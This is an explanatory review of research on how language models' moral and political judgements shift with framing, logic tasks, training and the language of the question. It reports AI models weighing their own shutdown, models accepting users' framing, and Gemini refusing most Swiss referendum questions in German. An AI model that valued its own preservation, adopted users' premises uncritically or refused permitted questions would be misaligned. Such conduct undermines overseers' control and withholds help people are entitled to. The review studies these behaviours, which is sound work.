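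The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, animals saved, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome, with "no change" set at zero. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own preservation changed rank more than world events such as nuclear war, which barely changed.

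Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model on the main measures of both experiments. In the school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

The study's best-known figure, a median shift of 2.47, concerns the rate at which a model trades one outcome for another. For outcomes A and B, with μ as the estimated value in each setting, it is:

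shift = largest |μ(A)/μ(B)| across the five settings / smallest |μ(A)/μ(B)| across the five settings

If a model values A twice as much as B in the setting with the lowest ratio, a shift of 2.47 means that it values A nearly five times as much as B in the setting with the highest. The figure measures how much the ratio changes for the median pair of outcomes, not how often models change their minds.

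The figure also compares the most extreme two of five settings, and noise alone would make their estimates differ even if the setting had no effect. The typical shift between two settings was smaller, at 1.55. For human lives measured against a million dollars, the largest ratio was 1.84 times the smallest. That is still a large difference for someone who wants to know how a model weighs money against safety.

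Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a model's preferences changed or whether it was imitating a Reddit user. Imitation would be reasonable in creative writing, but in a policy argument either could be a problem, because a ministry that uses one model to write both a briefing and a press article might get arguments based on different values. Similarly, models scored the same policy differently depending on which country was named as its sponsor.

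### Reasoning from rules and principles

A model can have stable value premises and still draw the wrong conclusions from them. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama 3 models and Phi-4 could reason correctly about what is required or permitted. All five are much less capable than the models in use in December 2026.

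One valid inference runs:

- It is obligatory to answer your question.
- Therefore, it is permitted to answer your question.

An invalid one runs:

- If Mia is a first-year student, then she must submit assignments.
- Mia is not a first-year student.
- Therefore, Mia is not required to submit assignments.

The second fails because another rule, such as one for second-year students, might require assignments from Mia. The same mistake is easy to make about policy. Even if every city with jammed roads should charge drivers, it doesn't follow that a city with clear roads shouldn't, because air pollution might be reason enough.

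GPT-4o got 84% of the one-premise inferences right without help and 97% after seeing one worked example of each pattern. On inferences with two premises, such as Mia's, it got 78% right without examples and did worst on patterns containing a negation. On the one-premise problems, it scored 94% when the statements fitted common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, although the subject matter of an inference doesn't affect whether it is valid.

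The models often rejected the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", while accepting the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Some of this comes from the wording of the test. Given the premise that you must look after your health, GPT-4o refused to conclude that you "can choose to" do so, reasoning that a duty leaves no choice. The test marked this answer wrong, although it is a fair reading of the English.

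Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked whether models stay consistent within a single ethical theory. They tested three fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote nine short comments, three each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, meant to suggest the theory's reasoning without naming it. They translated the replies into formal logic, with help from Gemini, and looked for contradictions between pairs of replies.

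The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from one theory applied to one scenario, in which someone lies to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. Three models each gave three pairs of replies, and seven of the nine pairs contained a conflict. Across all four scenarios, the rate under deontology was 25%, and in two scenarios it was zero. The paper gives a rate of 22% for utilitarianism, although its own figures for each model and scenario average 19%.

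Even the lower figures are hard to interpret, because the comments pushed the models in different directions. In the dementia scenario, one comment described the lie as a violation of a universal duty and asked if "this", meaning the lie, was morally correct. Another criticised telling the truth as rigid rule-following and asked the same question about honesty. Llama called both situations complex and said that the answer depended on several considerations. Most readers would not call these replies contradictory.

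A scenario about dividing a library budget has a different problem. According to one utilitarian comment, funding small rural branches would do more good than adding convenience in the city. According to another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should respond differently to the two comments because the stated consequences differ. Nokhiz and colleagues count Llama's change of position as an inconsistency, but it looks more like warranted adaptation.

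### Training a model to be consistent

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* why training a model to be consistent may not be enough. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, on 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair in both orders, and the training made it more likely to write the kind of argument it preferred.

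The trained model argued more decisively, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. It was also more consistent on ambiguous moral choices, where reversing the order of the two options changed 6.6% of its verdicts, compared with 14.3% for the original model.

The model's judgement did not improve. On 1,391 posts from people seeking advice, it accepted the user's framing of the problem in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2%. The model scored these replies itself, but rescoring by a larger model also showed an increase. It sided with whichever party told the story 44.0% of the time, about the same as the 45.3% before. It picked the correct moral of a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%.

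De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a model trained to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the user's question. This would be a serious flaw in a policy adviser. If a resident of Gothenburg asked for a defence of the congestion charge "since most of us take the train", the model would produce the same confident argument every time without mentioning that most residents don't take the train.

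The experiment used one small model and one training run for each version of the method, although two variants of the training showed the same split between consistency and judgement. The split also appeared without any training. When the original model's prompt included four chosen examples of decisive answers, reversing the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

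## Moral dilemmas posed in several languages

A model can give the same verdict on every English wording of a moral dilemma and still give a different verdict in Arabic, because it learned the two languages from different texts. Researchers test for this by posing the same dilemma in several languages. Most of the dilemmas involve self-driving cars or family quarrels rather than public policy.

### Early tests

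*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (Agarwal et al., 2024) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 on four dilemmas in English and six other languages. On one dilemma, GPT-4's usual verdict in most of the other languages was the opposite of its verdict in English.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) covered far more languages. It built on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from more than 200 countries decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers wrote 460 such dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. The dilemmas measured six preferences, such as saving the young over the old or people over pets.

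All the models' answers varied with the language. In Georgian and Filipino, for example, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes chose to save pets over people, while in most other languages it always saved the people. Few models came close to human preferences overall, but the fit was no worse in languages with fewer speakers. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 2.45 is the worst possible, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

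That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text in that language a model has learned from. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but relatively little text online. Differences in wording may also explain some of the variation between languages. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed only 76% of the time.

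All of these models are well behind those in use in December 2026. The early studies also used questions machine-translated from English, and none separated the language of the question from the language in which the model reasons. Later researchers have fixed both weaknesses and used newer models.

### Scoring models against each language's own speakers

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the translation problem by adding questions that needed no translation. The current version covers 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Most of the models are small, and they include Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026.

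The models judged cases from four datasets. A "correct" judgment means only that the model agreed with the people who supplied the dataset's answers. English speakers supplied the answers for MoralExceptQA and ETHICS, and Chinese speakers supplied them for CMoralEval. A translation program put these three datasets into the other languages. For UniMoral, speakers of each language supplied both the scenarios and the answers.

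The study reports F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. As an invented example, suppose people judge 50 of 100 acts permissible. A model calls 40 acts permissible, and people agree about 30 of them. The model's precision is 30/40 = 0.75, the share of its "permissible" verdicts that people agree with. Its recall is 30/50 = 0.60, the share of people's "permissible" verdicts that it found. Then:

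F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The same calculation for "not permissible" gives 0.73. Farid and colleagues average the scores for the answers, weighting each by how often people gave that answer. The average here is 0.70, where a perfect score is 1.

On the native questions in UniMoral, the 13 models scored as follows.

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
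|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Models still did better in English when Hindi speakers wrote the answers for Hindi, so the advantage can't be explained only by English speakers having written the answers. The result also makes it hard to defend the models' changing verdicts as cultural adaptation, because a model that adapted to Hindi speakers' views should agree with Hindi speakers.

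However, the Hindi score of 0.32 is suspiciously low. The UniMoral questions ask for a choice between two actions, and a model that always picked the same option would score about 0.33 if the correct answers were evenly split. The Hindi score therefore suggests that something went wrong before the model made any moral judgement.

The scores of individual models support the same conclusion. On the ETHICS questions about duties, Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.94 in Russian and 0.13 in Hindi, but it scored 0.93 in Hindi on the questions about justice. A model can score 0.13 on yes-or-no questions only if nearly all its answers are wrong or unreadable. A badly translated prompt or a formatting problem seems a much more likely cause than a moral outlook that reverses when the subject is duty. Farid and colleagues print one example in which the Hindi reply contained no readable verdict.

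The native test also has drawbacks. Its scenarios differ between languages, so some languages may have harder questions, and there are only 194 questions per language. The Chinese-made questions are even less useful, because the best score on them, 0.51 in Russian, is about what guessing would achieve.

Comparing a model's verdicts on the same question in different languages does not require knowing the correct answer. On the questions originally written in English, the models gave different verdicts in English and Spanish 18% of the time, and in English and Chinese 21% of the time. These rates overstate the effect of language itself, because repeating or rewording a question within one language also changes verdicts.

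### Different verdicts, similar reasons

Farid and colleagues then looked at the reasons Qwen3.5-27B gave for its verdicts. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each explanation for ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism was the most prominent theory in five of the six languages, at 38% to 56%. In Hindi, deontology came first with 38%. The researchers conclude that changing the language affects the verdict much more than the kind of reasoning.

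An expert checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi and mostly agreed with the labels. The prompts are a bigger problem, because for most of the ETHICS questions they named the theory or principle to apply. One Hindi prompt, for example, described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The instructions were the same in every language, so the test itself created part of the similarity. The results also come from a single model, and a model judge can label two arguments utilitarian even if they weigh quite different consequences.

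Still, the finding is plausible, and it matters for policy arguments. Two models could both argue from the costs and benefits of Stockholm's congestion charge, with one supporting the charge and the other opposing it. Someone who checked only their style of reasoning would call them consistent.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model asked a question in Chinese often reasons in Chinese too. If its verdict differs from the one it gives in English, the cause could be the input language (the language of the dilemma) or the reasoning language (the language in which the model writes out its thoughts before answering). Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*.

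The study used 847 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva had used, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas rewritten in the same style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, then judged every dilemma in all four combinations of English or Chinese text with English or Chinese reasoning. The prompt set the reasoning language by telling the model, for instance, that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese.

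Y is the percentage of verdicts that blame the narrator. The brackets below list the input language first and the reasoning language second, with E for English and C for Chinese.

Input effect = ½ × ( |Y(C,E) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(E,C)| )

Reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(E,C) − Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C) − Y(C,E)| )

Each formula compares the results when one language changes and the other stays fixed. It does this twice and averages the sizes of the two differences. The numbers in this table are invented.

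| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 50% | 40% |
| Chinese dilemma | 47% | 39% |

The input effect is ½ × (3 + 1) = 2 points, and the reasoning effect is ½ × (10 + 8) = 9 points. An ordinary test would compare only the 50% with the 39%, which would show the 11-point gap but not separate the two effects.

In the real data, the reasoning effect averaged 7.2 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas and the input effect averaged 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, they averaged 6.9 and 3.3. The verdict rates that the paper lists for individual models don't reproduce these averages, but Li and colleagues found similar effects, of 7.8 and 3.4 points, when they repeated the Reddit experiment with eight of the models and translations from Google Translate.

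The effects varied widely between models. In the repeat experiment, the reasoning language mattered far more than the input language for Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. For the other five models, the two effects were about equal or the input language mattered more. The effect of reasoning language was 27.9 points for Ernie, and without Ernie the averages would be 4.9 and 2.9.

The models also did not always reason in the language they were told to use. They nearly always switched to Chinese when told to, but some rarely or never switched to English when the dilemma was in Chinese. Among the models that mostly complied, the reasoning effect on the Chinese dilemmas was 1.6 times the input effect, rather than twice.

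It is also unclear whether Chinese itself is responsible. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts. The researchers tested no other languages, so reasoning in Hindi or Arabic might have the same effect or none.

The twofold difference is in the overall rate of blame, not the number of verdicts that changed. Depending on the model, changing the reasoning language flipped between 0.8 and 1.15 times as many verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas as changing the input language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, the range was about 0.6 to 1.1. The overall rate probably differs more because switching to Chinese reasoning mostly makes verdicts more lenient, while switching the input language flips verdicts in both directions and those flips cancel out.

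### Four classes of model

Li and colleagues sort the models by how often their verdicts flip and by whether the balance between the two kinds of flip stays the same from the Reddit dilemmas to the Chinese ones. The balance counts as changed when, for example, a model that was about equally sensitive to both languages becomes clearly more sensitive to the input language.

| | Same balance on both sets | Balance changes between sets |
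|---|---|---|
| Fewer flips | Coherent: DeepSeek | Context-sensitive: Claude, Grok, GLM |
| More flips | Unstable: Ernie, Qwen, Nemotron, Magistral | Volatile: GPT-OSS |

The idea is that a developer can work on an unstable model because its weaknesses are the same everywhere, whereas a volatile model's weaknesses vary with the material.

The category names are firmer than the evidence supports. The cut-off between fewer and more flips is 21%, the median of these nine models, and GPT-OSS is exactly at the cut-off. DeepSeek counts as coherent although up to 17.4% of its verdicts flipped. The researchers describe their cut-offs as illustrative. They also ran each condition only once, so the flip rates include any changes that would have occurred if the same condition had simply been run again.

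The framework is more useful for showing what ordinary tests miss. If Chinese input raised the rate of blame by 10 points and Chinese reasoning lowered it by 10, a comparison of all-English with all-Chinese conditions would find no overall difference. The model would look stable until someone gave it a Chinese document and asked for an analysis in English, a normal request from a ministry or company. Testing on one kind of material can also mislead. Four of the nine models seemed equally sensitive to the input language and the reasoning language on the Reddit posts, but were more sensitive to the input language on the Chinese dilemmas.

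### Does it help to supply the principle?

If a model's values shift with the language, the person asking could state the values in the question, so that the model has to apply a principle instead of choosing one. For example, an official might tell the model that a city should charge drivers only if most commuters can use public transport.

Agarwal and colleagues tried this with their four dilemmas, each paired with 18 written ethical policies that stated which value should take priority. The most abstract kind put loyalty above impartiality, while the most specific put a researcher's loyalty to her friend Aisha above the scientific norms of publishing. The table shows how often GPT-4 reached the verdict the policy called for.

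| English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Swahili | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 88% | 87% | 79% | 72% | 70% | 63% |

Every policy had an opposite, so a model that always gave the same verdict, whatever the policy, would score about 50%. Against that baseline, GPT-4 responded only modestly to the policies in Hindi, and ChatGPT, which scored 50% in both Spanish and Swahili, may hardly have used them. These models were inconsistent across languages even when the principle was clearly written down.

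Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*. They tested five models in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian on single sentences, paragraphs and longer documents. Only the longer documents stated moral principles. The table shows average accuracy across the five languages.

| Model | Sentences | Paragraphs | Documents with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
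| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.7% | 72.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.5% | 64.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6% | 67.5% | 57.3% |
| Mixtral | 80.4% | 73.2% | 49.8% |

Accuracy on the documents, the longest texts, recovered for three of the five models and fell further for the other two. The researchers suggest that the stated principles explain the recovery. But the documents also posed a different task, with three possible answers instead of two, so the study can't isolate the effect of the principles. The gap between languages also remained. GPT-4 scored higher in English than in its weakest language by 4.2 points on the paragraphs and 9.1 points on the documents.

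*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the best-controlled and most recent test. It involved a Korean business assistant that had to apply written company policies. For each request, the assistant chose one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, passing the matter to a person or refusing.

The researchers used a program to generate the facts of each scenario, such as whether the policy prohibited the request, and to calculate the one correct action without relying on human opinion. Other models then wrote the scenario from those facts separately in Korean and in English, so neither version was a translation. They also wrote a second Korean version, to measure how much a fresh wording alone would change the results.

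When the assistant could reason first, it chose correctly 89.2% of the time in Korean and 88.3% in English on the 286 scenarios that passed all the checks. The difference is 0.8 points (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse in English to 0.9 points better). Rewriting the scenarios in Korean changed accuracy by 0.5 points. Han and colleagues had decided in advance to count a difference between languages as a language effect only if it was at least twice as large as that change, so they found none. The language of the surrounding instructions made no clear difference either.

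The researchers stress that this does not prove the two languages are equivalent. They tested one model on invented policies, and the interval does not rule out a small disadvantage in English. The Korean and English versions of a scenario led to different actions 6% of the time. The result is still encouraging, because all of the model's specialised training on such decisions was in Korean. Reasoning mattered much more than language, raising accuracy by 17 points on the full set of 300 Korean scenarios.

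This assistant may have done so much better across languages than GPT-4 did in 2023 for several reasons. It is a newer model, and the comparison involved only two languages. The task may also be easier to keep consistent. A company policy that prohibits a refund requires no judgment from the model, whereas "loyalty before impartiality" still requires it to decide which action is loyal. The official's rule about public transport is closer to the refund case if the prompt also includes the number of commuters who can use it, while a request for a "fair" charge is closer to the loyalty case.

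### Translation errors

Translation can change the content of a dilemma. The Chinese versions of the Reddit posts in the study by Li and colleagues were deliberately colloquial, and some added a judgement. One English post mentions a sister-in-law who lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, she is "lying flat", slang for opting out of hard work. Such loaded wording can change verdicts even within one language.

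Google Translate, which adapts less freely, offers a partial check. With its translations, moving from all-English to all-Chinese conditions lowered the rate of blame by 2.6 points, compared with 5.6 points with the original translations. The difference is not statistically significant, but translation could still explain some of the shift. It explains less of the contrast between input and reasoning language, which remained with Google Translate.

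Farid and colleagues argue that translation is not the main cause in their study either. They converted samples of the scenarios into numerical representations of their meaning and found that translations of the same scenario clustered together. This shows that the translations kept the subject, but the method probably can't detect whether one sounded more reproachful. Their native questions are better evidence, since models still did worst in Arabic and Hindi when the scenarios weren't translated.

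### Unequal skill

A model may also understand some languages less well. In an example from Farid and colleagues, someone stops exercising with a trainer who is taking a break after overworking. The model accepted this excuse in English but rejected it in Arabic, reasoning that the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. That reasoning supports the excuse, so the Arabic verdict looks like a failure of comprehension rather than a different moral view.

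Agarwal and colleagues tried to distinguish a model's own values from a failure to understand the text, using two measures they call bias and confusion. Bias is the share of cases in which a model keeps its original verdict although the written policy calls for the opposite. Confusion is the share in which it abandons its original verdict although the policy supports it. A model with strong values of its own should show bias, while one that doesn't understand the text should show confusion as well. ChatGPT had the most bias, Llama 2 had the most confusion, and GPT-4 had the least of both. The researchers could not say whether the differences between languages reflected culture or poor performance.

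Training results suggest that differences between languages reflect the model's skill more than distinct moral views. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Indonesian questions with their correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 81% on the Vietnamese paragraphs and from 72% to 85% on the English ones. If the model had held distinct Vietnamese moral views, Indonesian examples should not have brought it so much closer to the same set of answers in both languages. The training could also have taught it the format of the test, which would be another kind of skill.

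Unequal skill is therefore probably the main reason for the low scores in Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. It is a weaker explanation for the shift between English and Chinese, because several of the models that became more lenient come from Chinese companies and handle both languages well.

### A real moral difference

The remaining possibility is that models hold different values in different languages. People's judgements also depend on language to some extent. Agarwal and colleagues note that bilingual people tend to make more utilitarian choices in a foreign language, perhaps because it feels less emotional.

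Models' verdicts mostly don't follow cultural lines, which suggests that the models haven't picked up each community's values. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's preferences, English was grouped with Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian with Kazakh and Uyghur. Farid and colleagues' native results are further evidence of this, as is their finding that local people's measured values rarely predicted the models' choices.

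Li and colleagues estimated how strongly concerns such as care, loyalty and authority influenced each model's verdicts. The order of these concerns stayed much the same in all four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the overall severity of the verdicts changed. This suggests that a model reasoning in Chinese has roughly the same priorities but is less likely to blame someone.

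In individual cases, the differences can look more cultural. In one post, a couple who have lost their home to medical debts move in with the wife's sister and shower together. The sister asks them to stop. When the post and the reasoning were in English, the model blamed the sister for restricting guests who were under great stress. When both were in Chinese, it sided with her, partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture".

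Nothing in the post indicates that the family is Chinese. The model may have guessed the setting from the language, or it may have followed the instruction to think as a native Chinese speaker. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the language effect shrank but did not disappear. Stating in both languages where the family lives would help show how much of the remaining effect comes from a guess about the setting.

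## Political questions asked in several languages

If a model can infer "Chinese family culture" from a question in Chinese, it might also infer a country's politics from the language of a question. Some researchers find that language changes a model's political position a great deal, while others find almost no effect.

### Abortion in Polish and Swedish

Walker and Timoneda (*Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, 2025) chose languages spoken mostly in one country, so that local opinion should show up in the training text. Poland and Sweden differ widely on abortion. In a Pew survey of ten European countries, 36% of Poles said abortion should be illegal, the highest share, compared with 4% of Swedes, the lowest (cited in Notes from Poland, 2025).

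The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long outdated, finish the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each language. They did the same with "The independence of Catalonia will be" in Catalan and Spanish. Two people then labelled the completions.

| Number of completions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on abortion, in Polish | 109 | 161 |
| Liberal on abortion, in Swedish | 147 | 213 |
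| Liberal on abortion, in English | 129 | 448 |
| Against Catalan independence, in Spanish | 169 | 84 |
| Against Catalan independence, in Catalan | 64 | 14 |

The differences match local opinion. In Swedish, the models more often wrote that the woman was "allowed to choose", and in Polish they more often called her a "murderer". The gap between Swedish and Polish is about 8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4. The jump in English from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is much larger. Walker and Timoneda attribute it to OpenAI's efforts to filter GPT-4's output, but this is hard to confirm because the two models also differ in other ways.

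The prompt had only one wording in each language, and the wordings don't quite match. The Polish sentence is in the past tense, and the Swedish one ends with an extra word, *det* ("it"). Repeating a prompt 500 times measures that prompt's effect precisely but doesn't show what another wording would have done. The 84 Spanish completions from GPT-4 said that the decision belonged solely to the Spanish government, which is partly a claim about constitutional law.

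In a second test, the models labelled 377 tweets by members of the US Congress, machine-translated into Polish and Swedish, on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. GPT-4 was more likely to call a tweet about economics left-leaning in Swedish (69%) than in Polish (41%). The researchers take this as further evidence of a conservative lean in Polish. But labelling a tweet left-wing is not the same as endorsing it, and a conservative reader would probably see more tweets as left-wing. The language clearly changed the labels, but it is doubtful that the labels reflect Polish political views.

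### Swiss referendums in four languages

The sentence about abortion names no country, so a model may reasonably guess one from the language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) avoids this problem by using Swiss federal referendums, where the country is the same in every language. The government publishes a booklet about each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh (which has about 60,000 regular speakers), so researchers don't need to translate the proposals themselves.

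Nine models read the official summaries of 48 proposals that were put to a vote between March 2021 and March 2026, and answered yes or no to each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the questions in German, so the analysis covers the other eight models.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
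| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Llama approved nearly everything in Italian. Mistral's approval rate was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused to answer. Counting those refusals as "no" would lower the Romansh rate to about 48%, still far above the German rate. Llama and Mistral were the only models with statistically significant differences between pairs of languages.

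The high scores also need careful interpretation. Grok rejected almost every proposal, so its four answers would usually match anyway. GPT-5.4's votes in German matched the real result in 97.9% of referendums, so it may have memorized the results from its training data, which would also make its votes the same in every language. Barmettler checked for this by comparing referendums held before and after a model's release. Llama and Command A did not do significantly worse on the later referendums, but each model had only eight of those.

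German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss vote differently on some subjects, including welfare and ties with the EU. The differences between the models' German and French answers did not follow this divide, although 48 votes are too few to rule out a weak link. At least in Switzerland, the changes look more like uneven handling of the languages than adaptation to their speakers.

Language also affected whether a model answered. Gemini refused 54% of the short questions in Romansh and 98% in German. Its refusal rate in German fell to 13% when it received the full booklet.

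Even within German, the models' answers depended on the form of the question. They tended to agree most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about policy proposals, but on the referendums most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. Results from one format may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would judge an actual bill.

### Finding a model's neutral point

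A yes-or-no vote shows only shifts large enough to change the verdict. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) looked for smaller shifts in what models write. The researchers tested 11 models from early 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. They collected about 74,000 texts across 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, which they call cells.

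For each cell, they located what they call the neutral point:

1. The model writes ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. On public transport, for instance, one prompt might request a news article about cost "supporting urban mobility", another an editorial "opposing" it and a third a report "regarding" it.
2. A separate program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
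3. A simple classifier learns from the 20 one-sided texts which patterns in the numbers distinguish the case for from the case against.
4. The classifier scores each neutral text between −1, which resembles the case against, and +1, which resembles the case for.
5. The average score of the ten neutral texts is the neutral point.

If x is a text's list of numbers and β is the set of weights that the classifier has learned, the score is:

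s(x) = 2σ(x·β) − 1

Here σ converts the classifier's output into the probability that a text belongs to the "for" side. A neutral text with a probability of 70% scores 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40, so it leans towards that side. The researchers repeated this with three programs for step 2, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

Each cell has its own classifier, which compares the neutral texts only with arguments that the same model wrote in the same language. This avoids imposing an American idea of the political centre on Thai texts. But it also means that the neutral point can shift if either the neutral texts or the arguments change. If a model wrote a weak case against immigration in Thai, its Thai neutral point could shift even if its neutral texts had the same content in Thai and English.

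Three people checked the scores in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly to moderately with the scores (0.31 to 0.37), while two human raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. Ratings and scores correlated more strongly when averaged by topic (0.51 to 0.77), and the study bases its conclusions on averages.

### Language, model and wording

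The researchers then divided the total variation in the scores among its sources.

| Source of variation | Share of the total | Share without differences inside a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts inside one cell | 88.0% | – |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Anything involving the model | 1.4% | 12% |

Out of 100 units of variance, the prompt accounts for 88.0, language for 7.4 and the choice of model for 1.4. Language therefore matters about five times as much as the model, but only about a twelfth as much as the prompt. Its relative importance grows when texts are averaged, because differences between prompts largely cancel out. Averaging the ten texts in a cell reduces the prompts' contribution from 88 units to 8.8, and averaging across all 11 models as well reduces it to 0.8, while language still contributes 7.4.

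A reader of a single reply therefore can't tell whether its slant comes from the language or the wording of the request. A ministry that produces thousands of texts in two languages could see a consistent difference in slant between the languages, and switching models would do little to remove it.

The 88% labelled "wording" also includes differences in genre and subtopic, because prompts inside a cell asked for texts as different as an editorial on policing and a report on rehabilitation. The share stayed at about 87% when the researchers removed the randomness from five models' neutral texts, so random variation between runs is not the main cause. Some of the 88% is probably measurement error, because each classifier learned from only 20 texts. Prompts that affected all the models alike accounted for at most 45% of the variation inside cells.

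Most of the language effect depends on the topic. Language alone accounts for 1.0% of the total variation, and language combined with topic for 6.4%. For each topic, the table shows how far the average neutral point in each of five languages is from the topic's overall average. A positive number means the neutral point is closer to the case in favor.

| Topic | English | Arabic | Japanese | Portuguese | Chinese |
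|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | +0.71 | −0.96 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.43 | −0.18 | +0.24 | −0.32 |
| Nationalism | −0.46 | +0.29 | −0.14 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Public transport | −0.23 | +0.06 | +0.18 | −0.42 | +0.81 |

On public transport, the models score 1.2 units higher when asked in Chinese than when asked in Portuguese, and all 11 differ in this direction. On immigration, the scores are higher in Portuguese.

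Supporting a position is left-wing on some topics and conservative on others, so answers in a language with a conservative lean should score low on gender policies and high on national identity. Answers in Hindi do, but they also lean slightly towards immigration and renewable energy. No language among the 16 has answers that are conservative on every topic or liberal on every topic, so a developer can't correct the differences by adding a fixed amount for each language.

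Some of the positions are also vague. Hardly anyone opposes "urban mobility" or "medical services", and it isn't obvious how someone would argue against them. A neutral point on public transport is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would support a congestion charge.

Amayuelas and colleagues also used a model to judge whether requests for and against a position were met with equal willingness to help. In 14.5% of pairs, the responses were judged unequal, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and nearly always in favour of the "for" side. With a different judge model and a smaller sample, the rate was only about 3%, so the pattern is more certain than the rate. Models whose neutral points depended less on language also tended to treat the two sides more equally.

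### Eleven models with the same translated prompts

The 11 models shifted in similar ways. The mean correlation between each model's pattern and the average pattern of the other ten was 0.61. This might suggest that all the models learned the same political differences from text in each language.

But the models also received the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the building blocks of these prompts from English, once for each language. If its Chinese phrase for "urban mobility" sounds more like a government slogan than its Portuguese one, the translation would produce the shared pattern.

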